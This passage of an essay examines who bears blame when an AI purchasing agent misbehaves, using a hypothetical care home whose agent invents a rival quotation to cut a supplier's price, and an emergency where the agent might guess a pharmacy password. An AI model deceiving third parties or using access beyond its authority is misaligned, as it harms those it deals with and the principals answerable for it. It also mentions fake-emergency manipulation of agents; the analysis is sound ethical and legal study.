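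Blycha and colleagues argue that companies can no longer call such harm unforeseeable. Legally, only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not exactly how it happens, and published reports now describe agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions. On their view, a responsible director therefore has to plan for agents being unpredictable. This is convincing for companies with lawyers and engineers, but it would be harsh to expect a pensioner who uses an agent to book a holiday to have read the same reports.

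California is testing how much care the law requires of AI developers. On 16 November 2026 it sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and made misleading public statements about their safety.

### A care home's shopping

Miriam manages a small care home. She subscribes to Larder, a purchasing service whose AI agent emails suppliers and places orders. Larder built the agent on a model from a large AI company. Miriam asks the agent to get next month's food and cleaning supplies for under £4,000. The agent falsely tells a wholesaler that a competitor has offered a lower price, and the wholesaler takes £300 off the bill.

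Miriam's request did not cover the lie, and she had no reason to expect it, so she is not to blame. She should repay the £300 when she finds out, since she has no right to keep what the lie obtained. Larder is to blame if it gave the agent standing instructions to mention rival offers whether or not there were any, and perhaps also if it takes a share of every saving and never checks how the agent achieves them. The AI company is to blame if its own tests showed that the model invented quotations and it sold the model for negotiating without fixing the problem or warning anybody. If all three took proper care, nobody deserves blame, but Larder should cover any loss that remains, because it earns money from every order and can insure against the agent's mistakes much more easily than the wholesaler can.

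If Miriam had written, "Say whatever gets the price down, they never check," she would answer for the lie just as if she had said this to a human buyer. The AI company's published rule against deceiving people would not protect her, although the company and Larder might share the blame if the agent should have refused and they had done little to ensure it would.

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to buy something for under £4,000 and says nothing about methods, but the lowest price the agent can get honestly is £4,300. The agent's authority to buy has lapsed, and it should tell her so. It can nearly always email her for new instructions, whereas a messenger on a country road may have no way to ask.

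An emergency might extend the agent's authority. Suppose the fridge that holds the residents' insulin fails at two in the morning. The agent cannot reach Miriam or her deputy, so it pays £250 for a replacement delivery, though she has told it never to spend more than £100 on a courier. It does this on her behalf, and she should pay. But it would exceed its authority if it guessed a pharmacy's password and released the stock itself. Within a few seconds, it could alert all the care home's night staff and ring an out-of-hours chemist. Because software can contact so many people so quickly, an illegal method will seldom be the only one left.

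The agent also needs good evidence that the emergency is real. Anyone who can email it could try to get money or medicines by claiming that a resident is dying. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's new Spec lists manipulation by third parties as one of the main sources of risk. A reading from the fridge's thermometer is better evidence than a message from a stranger.

Finally, suppose that Miriam has seen false quotations in the agent's order log for three months and done nothing. A human buyer who knew this could infer that she didn't mind, and the agent might infer the same if it keeps a record of her reactions. If it starts every order afresh, it can't infer anything from her silence. But Miriam knows that the agent will use false quotations again next month and uses it anyway, like someone who hands a parcel to a messenger after he has said he will speed. She therefore answers for the next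 lie whether or not the agent has learned anything from her tolerance.

Most customers will never open the log. Miriam cannot reasonably be expected to read every email the agent sends, since she pays for the service to avoid writing them, and she has not condoned lies she had no reason to suspect. Larder, however, can search all its customers' logs. A false quotation that looks like a single mistake to Miriam may appear 5,000 times in those logs, and Larder cannot treat customers' silence as permission to continue if they never saw the falsehood.
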